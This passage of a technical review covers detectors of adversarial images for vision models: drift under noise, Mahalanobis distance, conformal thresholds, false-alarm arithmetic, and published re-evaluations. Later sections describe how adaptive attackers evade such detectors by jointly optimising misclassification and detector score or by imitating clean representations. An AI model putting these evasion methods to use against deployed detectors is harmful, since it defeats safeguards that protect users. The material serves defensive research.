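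Their explanation is that the attack has moved the image's representation into a small region that weak noise can't move it out of. Strong noise disrupts the perturbation, so the representation moves back towards that of the clean image. For example, if the attack moved a representation by 10, weak noise might then move it by 0.5, and a clean image's representation by 0.6. Strong noise might move the clean image's representation by 3, but the attacked one by 8, back towards its original position.

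The classification results support the second half of this explanation. CLIP classified 0.01% of the attacked images correctly without a defence, and 60.5% after Malik and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image. The noise destroyed much of the attack's effect but left enough of the picture to recognise. The evidence for a small, stable region around attacked images is less direct, because it comes mainly from the low drift that the region is meant to explain.

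#### Using drift as an alarm

Malik and colleagues use drift to decide when to apply existing defences. One of these, the test-time counterattack, alters a suspicious image again to push its representation away from where the attacker left it. The original version of the counterattack used unusually low drift under weak noise as the sign of an attack, and it often treated clean images as attacked.

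| Alarm | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| Counterattack after low drift, weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Counterattack after high drift, strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% |

The new alarm adds noise of up to 24/255 to an image and flags the image if the drift exceeds 0.85. It needs one extra pass through the encoder, compared with 256 for odds-testing. It flagged about 10% of clean images. That rate is tolerable here because a false alarm only triggers an unnecessary defence, but it would be far too high for a system that rejects every flagged image.

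The method needs no training, but choosing its settings requires attacked images. Malik and colleagues chose the noise strength and threshold that gave the best average of clean and attacked accuracy on the same eight datasets they used for their main results. The settings also worked on ImageNet and four variants of it, so they aren't narrowly fitted to those datasets. An operator with only clean images could set the threshold from the highest clean drifts, but couldn't tell which noise strengths lie past the crossover. Near the crossover, clean and attacked images have about the same drift, so no threshold would separate them. Comparing drift at several noise strengths could avoid the need to choose one, and Wan and Yang mention a detector, Defend-CLIP, that does this.

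#### Adversarially trained encoders

In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, attacked images drifted about as much as clean ones at every noise strength. Malik and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, because adversarial training brings clean and attacked representations closer together. Cianfarani and colleagues also found that the two kinds of representation were close in most layers of adversarially trained classifiers.

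These encoders still make mistakes under attack, even though the drift signal is missing. DeltaCLIP-L classified 49.9% of attacked images correctly, and FARE only 25.9%. Drift therefore can't reveal many of the attacks that still succeed. An operator who switches to an adversarially trained encoder may gain accuracy under attack but lose the ability to detect attacks by measuring drift.

### Data, cost and false alarms

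The methods differ in what they need before deployment and in the extra work they do for each input. The last column lists the attacks used in the tests described above.

| Method | Data needed | Extra work for each input | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled clean images, and attacked images to weight the layers | Distance to every class mean at each layer | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner, PGD |
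| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Clean images, and attacked images to combine the layers | Neighbour search at each layer | FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner, AutoAttack, Square |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Labelled clean images | Neighbour search through the training set at each layer | FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner, AutoAttack, Square |
| Layer-wise autoencoders | Unlabelled clean images; attacked images are optional | A few small autoencoders | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner, PGD |
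| Recovery and logit tests | Separate sets of unlabelled clean images for training, ranking and the threshold | Small regressors and one extra pass per transformation | FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner, AutoAttack, Square |
| Drift under strong noise | Clean and attacked images to choose the settings | One extra pass | PGD and a momentum-based variant of FGSM, Carlini and Wagner, attacks on the image encoder's features |

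Most of these results are AUROCs. A service that receives few attacks needs a very low false-positive rate, and at that rate a detector with an excellent AUROC may still miss many attacks. Wan and Yang designed a detector for this situation. It averages the scores of three small functions trained on features from CLIP's image encoder, and flags an image only if the average passes a threshold and a separate support vector machine classifies the image as attacked. Requiring both removes some false alarms, but any attack that the support vector machine misses gets through.

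On ImageNet, Wan and Yang's detector caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images. The best competing detector, which compares each image with a padded copy, caught 95.56% and wrongly flagged 89. Wan and Yang's detector had been trained on PGD attacks with the same budget of 3/255, so the test used a familiar attack. If the false-alarm rate held in use, a service with 100,000 images a day would get about 27 false alarms daily, instead of the 5,000 in the earlier example.

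## Which clean data should serve as the reference?

A false-positive rate measured on one kind of clean image may not hold for another. Wan and Yang set thresholds for several detectors on ImageNet photographs, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and then tested the detectors on satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset. GeoLID, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, flagged 56.95% of the clean satellite images. After they reset its threshold with 3,000 clean satellite images, it flagged only 0.2%, but it caught 29% of attacks instead of 84%.

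Only the clean images used to set the threshold had changed. Many detectors also use clean images to estimate the averages, spreads or neighbours that go into the score, so a different reference set can change the score itself.

### How many clean images does a score need?

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tested how many images centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs for stable scores. The study compared 64 vision models on subsets of ImageNet with 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 images from each of the 1,000 classes, and checked how much the scores changed from one size to the next. For most versions of CKA, including linear CKA, the scores stabilized at 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total. A version with a narrow Gaussian kernel needed 30,000, and even then its scores varied slightly more between random subsets than linear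 CKA's did with 10,000.

A narrow kernel needs more images because it gives almost no weight to any but the closest pairs. Two images five kernel widths apart have a similarity of $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004, so the score depends on the few pairs that lie near each other. Larger sets also take more computation and memory because CKA compares every image with every other. Its similarity tables have 100 million entries for 10,000 images and 900 million for 30,000.

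These figures come from comparisons between different networks on clean images, so they are only a starting point for comparing clean and attacked images in one network. A researcher can run the same check by doubling the number of images until the score stops changing. The score should be debiased CKA, because ordinary CKA is biased upward in small samples.

Mahalanobis distance relies on an estimated covariance matrix, so it needs many more clean images than the layer has activations. Suppose a layer has 512 activations, the clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution, and a researcher estimates the mean and covariance from 1,000 images. The average squared distance is about 511 for those images but about 1,050 for new clean images from the same distribution, because the estimates fit random variation in the first 1,000. A threshold set on the fitting images would therefore flag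 almost every new clean image. With 10,000 fitting images, the average for new ones falls to about 540.

Shrinkage reduces this problem by blending the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, such as one with the same variance in every direction. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested it in detectors that flag written user requests outside a known list of categories, using representations of 768 numbers each. With five examples per category, shrinkage improved detection on every dataset. With ten examples from each of 150 categories, or 1,500 in all, the uncorrected estimate did about as well.

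Estimating a separate covariance for each class takes even more data. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that when a class has fewer examples than the representation has dimensions, the result depends strongly on the researcher's initial assumptions.

### Classes, sources and file formats

Normalised deviation divides by the clean distance, which depends on the mix of classes in the reference set. Suppose two images of the same class are 6 apart on average and two of different classes are 20 apart. If half the reference images are cats and half are dogs, half of all pairs contain both classes, and the average distance is 13. If 90% are cats, only 18% of pairs contain both, and the average is about 8.5. An attack that moves an image by 6.5 has a normalised deviation of 0.5 with the balanced set and 0.76 with the unbalanced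 one.

A single threshold can also hide differences between classes. If 90% of clean inputs are cats with a false-positive rate of 4%, and 10% are dogs with a rate of 14%, the overall rate is 5%, but about one in seven clean dog inputs is flagged. Using equal numbers of inputs per class is sensible for comparing networks. A threshold for a working system should be based on the mix of classes that the system receives, with the false-positive rate checked separately for each class.

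Adding categories also changes the scores. In the experiments with user requests, going from 3 known categories to 20 reduced the distance between an unfamiliar request and the nearest category centre by 20%. A threshold set for 3 categories would miss more of the unfamiliar requests if it were used with 20.

The source of the images affects how similar the same networks appear. Ciernik and colleagues found that models trained on labelled images looked very similar on photographs of pets but much less similar on ImageNet. A CKA score therefore describes a network on a particular set of images.

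#### Compression and rotation

Clean and altered images often reach a detector in different file formats. GenImage, a collection for training detectors of AI-generated images, stores its real photographs as JPEG files and its generated images uncompressed. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) took detectors trained on this collection and tested them on uncompressed real photographs of faces. The detectors classified 80.4% of the photographs as real, and 100% after the photographs were heavily JPEG-compressed, so they had partly learned to treat compressed images as real.

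The same mismatch can make a detector look robust. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector's AUROC rose when the researchers compressed all the images. They traced the rise to the file formats: the real photographs had already been through JPEG compression, so another round damaged them less than it damaged the generated images.

An experiment on adversarial images has the same fault if the clean images are JPEG files and the attacked ones are saved without compression. The fix is to put every clean image through all the same steps as its attacked version, including decoding, resizing and saving, except the perturbation.

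Paired comparisons can also go wrong when the two images have different orientations. Hill (2026), in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, found that 28 of 100 attacked photographs were rotated relative to their clean originals. Phones often store a portrait photograph sideways with a tag that records how to rotate it for display, and the attack code had ignored the tag. The error barely affected the detection results, but it invalidated two other experiments, which Hill withdrew. In those experiments, an image generator had seemed to invert the brightness of some pictures, but it had only turned them upright. Hill had compared only the pictures' scores for some time, and found the mistake by looking at the pictures themselves.

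### A perfect pilot that caught nothing

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, describe a detector that was perfect in a small trial but useless at full scale. For their entry in ImageCLEF 2026, a contest to create and detect deepfakes, they generated 1,002 synthetic faces and perturbed them by up to 2/255 so that deepfake detectors would classify them as real. They then tried to detect the perturbation itself, using four groups of images.

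| Group | Content | Extra JPEG compression | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Frames from videos of people | No | No |
| Compressed real | The same kind of video frames | Yes | No |
| Clean fake | Synthetic faces | No | No |
| Adversarial | Synthetic faces | No | Yes |

Their simplest Mahalanobis score used one late layer of a deepfake detector and measured the distance to the nearer of two class means, real and fake. Contrary to their expectation, the compressed real images usually lay further out than the adversarial ones, so flagging the most distant images would mainly have caught compressed video frames. The AUROC for adversarial against compressed real images was between 0.010 and 0.182 across two deepfake detectors and two compression levels. At 0.010, the compressed image has the higher score in 99% of pairs.

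Reversing the score would not have fixed this. Against all the unattacked images together, the AUROC was 0.515 for one deepfake detector and 0.427 for the other, so the reversed scores would also have been close to chance.

#### From 1.000 to zero

Kim and colleagues then used a logistic regression to weight and combine Mahalanobis distances from five layers of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. In a pilot with 100 images per group, the combination had an AUROC of 1.000 against each of the three unattacked groups, even though single layers still failed against the compressed images, with an AUROC as low as 0.193.

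For the contest's 24,404 test images, they re-estimated the means and covariances from the pilot and test images together but kept the decision boundary that the regression had learned from the pilot distances. The average distance rose from 224 to 1,514, and the detector flagged none of their own 1,002 adversarial images.

They attribute the rise to a broader covariance in the larger set. A broader covariance alone would make the distances smaller, because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread. Weaker shrinkage is a more plausible cause, since their method shrinks the covariance less when there are more images. Suppose the clean variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an image lies 0.3 from the mean in the second direction. Its distance is 3 with the true covariance, but only 0.59 if shrinkage moves both variances halfway to their average. Reducing the shrinkage can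 make distances several times larger even if no image moves.

It also seems odd that larger distances produced no alarms. The regression probably gave some layers negative weights, since compressed images ranked above adversarial ones in at least one layer.

Another fault of the new reference was that it included the images under test, so what counted as normal depended partly on adversarial images. If Kim and colleagues had kept the pilot reference, each pilot image would have received the same score as before, whatever else was in the test set.

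The collapse shows that a decision boundary is valid only for the reference used to set it. It is weaker evidence that Mahalanobis distance can't work at scale, because the reference and the test images changed at the same time. Still, a change in feature scale can't fully explain the collapse. Kim and colleagues tried five repairs, including rescaling the features and setting a new threshold, and none caught more than 4.4% of their adversarial images.

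#### What could the pilot have shown?

The adversarial images were synthetic faces, while the real images were video frames. A score that depended only on whether a face was synthetic could have separated these two groups perfectly, and could have done the same for the adversarial images and the compressed frames. Only the comparison with clean fakes isolates the perturbation, because clean fakes are synthetic faces from the same process before the attack.

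The pilot's AUROC on that comparison was high, at 1.000 for four layers and 0.923 for the last one. But Kim and colleagues seem to have estimated the means and covariances from the same pilot images they tested. With 100 images per group and about a thousand features per layer, the unattacked images would score low partly because the estimate was fitted to them, an effect that shrinkage reduces but doesn't remove.

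A better design would include attacks on some of the video frames as well as the synthetic faces, and a compressed copy of every image. That gives eight groups, and any two that differ in only one respect give a fair comparison. The reference images would come from other videos and other synthetic people.

Kim and colleagues eventually gave up on reference distributions and measured how much a smoothing filter changed a deepfake detector's output. With their best detector, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.98 for four sources of attacked images, but it fell to between 0.58 and 0.79 after moderate JPEG compression. They see an advantage in not having to recalibrate this score for each new population, but an operator still has to choose a threshold, and compression clearly changes the scores.

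### Which benign controls?

Kim and colleagues' earliest attempt shows why the choice of control matters. They measured how cropping an image changed the outputs of eight deepfake detectors, and these changes separated adversarial from clean images with an AUROC of 0.981. They then altered 20 real images in several harmless ways. JPEG compression produced a pattern of responses close to the adversarial one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96. Gaussian noise gave 0.68 to 0.89, depending on its strength. A researcher who had used only strong noise as a control would have missed that a harmless change can produce nearly the same pattern as an adversarial one.

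The detector flagged 87.2% of the contest images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50 and 6.7% of those at 90 or above. The organisers had not released the compression history, so Kim and colleagues estimated it from block patterns in the images. Some of the flagged images may have been adversarial, but that is unlikely to explain such a steep trend.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a standard collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images as its control and reports a detection accuracy of 96.43% under Gaussian noise. This is evidence about noise, but the detector could behave quite differently on the compressed, blurred or foggy images that the collection also includes.

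Geometric changes need their own control. Hill compared small patches of each image with the patches in the same positions in the original. The resulting score perfectly separated attacked photographs from mildly compressed or resized ones. But it also flagged every centre-cropped photograph, because cropping moves the content of every patch. Cropping affected a whole-image score much less.

The best controls are the changes that real inputs undergo before they reach the system. For a photo-sharing service, those would include repeated compression, resizing, cropping and screenshots. Noise with the same $L_2$ norm as the attack is still worth including.

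### Setting a threshold from clean scores

To set a threshold, score $n$ clean images that played no part in building the detector, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

If a new clean image comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the $n+1$ intervals created by the sorted scores, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most $\alpha$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents this as a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that give such guarantees no matter how the detector calculates its scores.

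An equivalent method gives each input a conformal p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study its properties. If a high score is suspicious, the p-value of an input with score $s$ is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the clean scores. With 999 clean scores, of which four are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The operator flags the input if $p\le\alpha$. The p-value can never be below $1/(n+1)$, so 99 clean images can't support a false-positive target below 1%.

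#### How certain is the false-positive rate?

The guarantee holds on average over the clean sets the operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that an operator usually has only one set, and if that set is "unlucky," the real rate can stay above the target for as long as the threshold is in use.

Testing more clean images reduces this uncertainty. If the false-positive rate is $p$, the chance that none of $n$ clean images exceeds the threshold is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p\approx 3/n$. So if 100 clean images produce no false positives, the true rate may still be about 3%. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 clean images a day would flag 3,000 of them. The same limit applies if the operator sets the threshold at the highest of the $n$ scores.

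| Clean images | Lowest possible p-value | Highest plausible rate after no false alarms | True rate when the target is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The last column gives the range that contains the true rate for nine in ten clean sets, if the scores have no ties. By this standard, the gap between the 5.6% that Yun and colleagues measured and their 5% target could easily be due to chance.

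Wan and Yang use a stricter rule that keeps the true rate below the target for at least 95% of clean sets. With 50,000 clean images and a target of 0.1%, the ordinary rule leaves 49 scores above the threshold, while theirs leaves about 38. For this target, their rule needs at least 2,995 clean images, a minimum that follows from the same formula as the $3/n$ limit.

None of these guarantees applies if the detector starts receiving a different kind of image. When Yun and colleagues tested their detector on strongly shifted clean data, the old threshold sometimes flagged far too many images. Resetting the threshold with clean images from the new population brought the false-positive rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five cases.

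#### When the clean set isn't clean

A reference set collected from past traffic may include undetected attacked images. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that such contamination usually lowers the false-positive rate but makes the detector miss more attacks.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference images are adversarial and score higher than all the clean ones. With a target of 2%, the threshold is the 981st lowest score, which belongs to an adversarial image. Almost no clean image will exceed it, but only about 39% of new attacks of the same kind will. A threshold set on the 950 clean images alone would catch all of those attacks.

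Deleting the highest scores can cause the opposite error. If all 1,000 images were clean and the operator deleted the top 50 as suspicious, a threshold set to flag 2% of the remaining 950 would flag about 7% of clean images. Bashari and colleagues recommend having someone examine the highest-scoring images and removing only the confirmed outliers. A person often can't see an adversarial perturbation, though, so records of where each image came from would be more useful than inspection.

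### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate false-positive rate doesn't tell an operator how many alarms will be correct. That also depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are modified, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and its false-positive rate is $f$, then the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In a service where one input in 1,000 is modified, a detector that catches 95% of modified inputs and has a 5% false-positive rate raises mostly false alarms. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 modified ones but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. Confirming a rate that low takes more than 3,100 clean test images, even if none of them sets off an alarm.

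Tuning a detector on an unrealistic mix of images can hide this problem. In the deepfake detection part of the contest, Kim and colleagues added a rule that caught 825 more of their 5,000 fake images and wrongly flagged 392 more of their 2,000 real ones. They chose it because 825 is larger than 392. But the rule caught an additional 16.5% of the fakes and flagged an additional 19.6% of the real images, so with equal numbers of each it would have added more errors than it removed. On the contest's two sets of real images, their system classified only 43% and 57% correctly.

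An operator can also control the expected share of alarms that are false, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to do this across many tests. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure remains valid on average with conformal p-values. In a service with 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, keeping the share to 10% requires p-values as low as about 0.0001, and computing these takes about 10,000 clean images.

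#### VoteAlign at low false-positive rates

In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang compare detectors at the low false-positive rates needed when attacks are rare. They set every detector's threshold on the same 50,000 clean ImageNet images, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, and tested it on 100,000 others. The attacks were PGD with 40 steps and APGD-DLR, a variant that adjusts its step size and uses a different loss. The last column applies the formula above to the PGD results, assuming one input in 1,000 is modified.

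| Detector | Clean images flagged | PGD attacks caught | APGD-DLR attacks caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.053% | 13.8% | 53.9% | 21% |
| GeoLID | 0.096% | 22.3% | 12.6% | 19% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.079% | 21.5% | 34.8% | 21% |
| CSR, which filters image frequencies | 0.099% | 76.6% | 18.6% | 44% |
| TTP, which pads the image | 0.089% | 95.6% | 59.1% | 52% |
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 99.5% | 79% |

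VoteAlign's false-positive rate is well below the target because Wan and Yang set the threshold using only its averaged score, and its second test then cancels some of the false alarms. Across ten training runs, the second test removed 62% of them and raised the average number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

Part of VoteAlign's lead may come from its training data rather than its design. It was trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, while GeoLID was trained on 256 and the other detectors in the table weren't trained on attacks at all.

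Wan and Yang compared file hashes to make sure no image appeared in more than one role. But they had already used the same test images in earlier reports, and repeated use can gradually fit a design to its test set. VoteAlign's false-positive rate ranged from 0.007% to 0.036% across different draws of 3,000 threshold images, and from 0.024% to 0.031% across draws of 20,000.

On the satellite images where GeoLID failed, VoteAlign flagged none of 2,000 clean images and caught every successful attack, even with the ImageNet threshold. By the $3/n$ rule, its actual false-positive rate on these images could be as high as 0.15%, several times its rate on ImageNet.

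### A checklist for a reference set

- Take the clean images from the population the detector will face, with the same cameras, subjects and mix of classes. For a comparison between networks, use equal numbers per class.
- Put clean and attacked images through the same decoding, resizing and saving. Look at a sample of the pairs side by side.
- Use separate images to build the score, set the threshold and test the result. Keep near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, in the same group.
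- Increase the number of images until the score stops changing. For Mahalanobis distance, use many more images than activations, or apply shrinkage.
- Choose the number of threshold images from the target false-positive rate. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 with the ordinary rule and 2,995 with the stricter one.
- Include an unattacked version of every attacked image, so that at least one comparison isolates the perturbation.
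- Score benign controls that match real processing, especially JPEG compression at several qualities, and report each one separately.
- Record where the reference images came from, and don't delete high scores just because they are high.
- Report the number of false alarms and the number of clean images tested, along with the share of correct alarms at a realistic attack rate.
- Keep the reference fixed once the threshold is set. If the network, the preprocessing or the reference changes, set the threshold again with new clean images.

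## Do these detectors hold up against an attacker who knows about them?

Most of these detectors don't hold up. The high detection rates described so far come from tests on attacks designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for a perturbation that makes the classifier get the image wrong while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. Both the classifier's output and the detector's score are calculated from the pixels, so the attacker can optimise them together.

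A detector is robust only if it flags every perturbation within the budget that fools the classifier, but a test with a fixed attack checks only one perturbation per image. Suppose a detector flags scores above 5. One perturbation within the budget makes the classifier label a cat as a dog with 99% confidence and scores 9. Another gives "dog" with 70% confidence and scores 3. An attack that only maximises the classifier's loss finds the first, and the detector catches it. An attacker who knows about the detector would use the second, because its score is below the threshold.

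### The re-evaluations of 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, six did significantly worse than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

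One of the ten detectors used the hidden layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. It caught about 99% of simple attacks, but against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images. A fully informed attacker evaded it completely by increasing the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still too small to see. The attacker didn't need access to the exact detector. When Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the detector on separate halves of the data, 84% of the images that evaded one copy also evaded the other, and making the perturbations 28% larger raised this to 98%.

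Some detectors failed because they measured a property that doesn't reliably separate attacked images from clean ones. One estimated how densely clean images of the predicted class surround an image in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images lay in denser regions than their originals, so a threshold on density couldn't work. Another detector looked for unusual values in the smallest principal components of the pixels, and worked on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in clean digits but not in attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the difference between clean and attacked images in these components disappeared.

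The most resistant detector randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the predictions varied. It still detected 60% of attacked images under Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, but with a better objective, their attack succeeded on 98%. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed perturbations about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) failed even against an attacker who ignored it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) generated images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, using a perturbation budget of about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the attacked images as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified images. Only some attacks, therefore, produce the high LID that the detector looks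 for.

Ma and colleagues, who proposed the detector, had tried an adaptive attack of their own, and it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain why. LID depends on which clean images are nearest, and that set changes as the attacked image moves, so the gradient for the current neighbours is a poor guide. The search got stuck, although undetected adversarial images did exist. (Ma and colleagues told them that they had not intended LID as a defence.)

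By 2020, nearly all new defences were published with adaptive tests, which use attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences. One was odds-testing, which flags images whose class scores change unusually under noise. Its designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255.

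This test detects ordinary attacks because they make the network abnormally confident or leave the image so close to a decision boundary that noise changes the label. An attacker can avoid both by imitating the class scores of a clean image from another class. This approach reduced detection to 17%, or 10% for a version that used ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also made the attack account for the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false-positive rate.

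They found that imitating a clean image's internal representation, as the attack by Sabour and colleagues does, works against many other detectors too.

### What makes an adaptive test convincing?

When an attack on a detector fails, either the detector is robust or the attack is poor. Athalye and colleagues list signs of a poor attack:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
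- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time.

In the last case, the attacker could replace the image with a clean photograph from another class, so if the attack fails, it must be because the search did not find an input that works, not because none exists.

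Tramèr and colleagues found that defence designers often reused an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence, without rethinking it for their own. Their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' attacks, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Standard attack suites therefore can't replace an attack built for each defence. In the more recent *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while a tailored attack succeeded on more than 85%.

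Attacks can have bugs as well, so the same paper recommends saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program that runs only the original defence. Carlini and Wagner add that designers should release their code, test on more than handwritten digits, and report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, robust detection is easier than robust classification by at most a factor of two in perturbation size. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, while a robust classifier has to recover the right label.

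Take a classifier with a detector attached, which either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an input $\hat x$:

1. Search all the points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for any point $x'$ that the detector accepts.
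2. Return the label that the system gives to $x'$.

If an attacker has moved the image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the label must be correct. The search can't come up empty, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. And whichever point $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

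So $x'$ lies in the region where the system gives either the correct label or none. The detector accepted $x'$, so the system's label for it is correct.

For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and $\varepsilon = 8$. The system labels everything up to 3 as a cat, rejects everything from there to 8, and labels anything beyond 8 as a dog. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, and every point it can accept is labeled "cat". If the attacker moves it to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and might return "dog". The guarantee therefore holds only up to a distance of 4, half the original 8.

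Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

#### Why nobody can run this classifier

An exhaustive search is usually infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so trying only two values for each would mean checking about $10^{925}$ images. Gradient methods are faster, but they can miss an input the detector would accept.

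The result matters because the construction needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it does far worse on new ones. If he is right, a detector that implies a far better classifier would be a breakthrough, even if that classifier were too slow to use. The argument would no longer be convincing if someone found a way to gain a lot of robustness from extra computation alone, but Tramèr knows of no way to do this.

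The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust within $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust within $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. However, this detector also rejects many clean images. If the classifier has a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 60%, the new system accepts and correctly labels only 60% of clean images.

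#### Checking detection claims

Tramèr used the proof to check 14 published detectors, including four from earlier sections. Where the designers hadn't reported robust accuracy, he calculated a lower limit on the figure their results implied by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. He then compared each detector's robust accuracy with that of the best robust classifier at half the attack budget. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier far better than any that existed.

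| Detector | Data and norm | Budget | Implied robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, $L_2$ | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Odds-testing | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Most of these claims are based on fixed attacks, which Tramèr treats as if they were the worst possible attacks. There is good reason to suspect a detector that fails the check, but passing is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. For example, odds-testing passed even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

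The same arithmetic applies to newer detectors. With the recovery and logit tests from *A Few Large Shifts*, the system accepted and correctly labelled 88.7% of clean images and missed 0.7% of PGD attacks at 8/255. If that held for every attack, it would imply that a classifier exists with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with the 79% in the table. We should therefore expect the system to do much worse under adaptive attack, and the paper reports that it does.

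Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees closely match the theory. One certified classifier has a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. The detector handles perturbations twice as large at a similar accuracy, which is a real gain but smaller than many designers have claimed. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover adversarial patches (sticker-like blocks of altered pixels) as they are usually measured.

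### Recent detectors under adaptive attack

Two papers from 2025 and 2026, *A Few Large Shifts* and *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), report results for their detectors against attackers who know both the classifier and the detector in full. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images designed to fool both networks. Their detector flags an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. They call the method signature-guided training because the training images must also imitate the "activation signature" of the wrong class, a pattern of hidden activations typical of clean images in that class.

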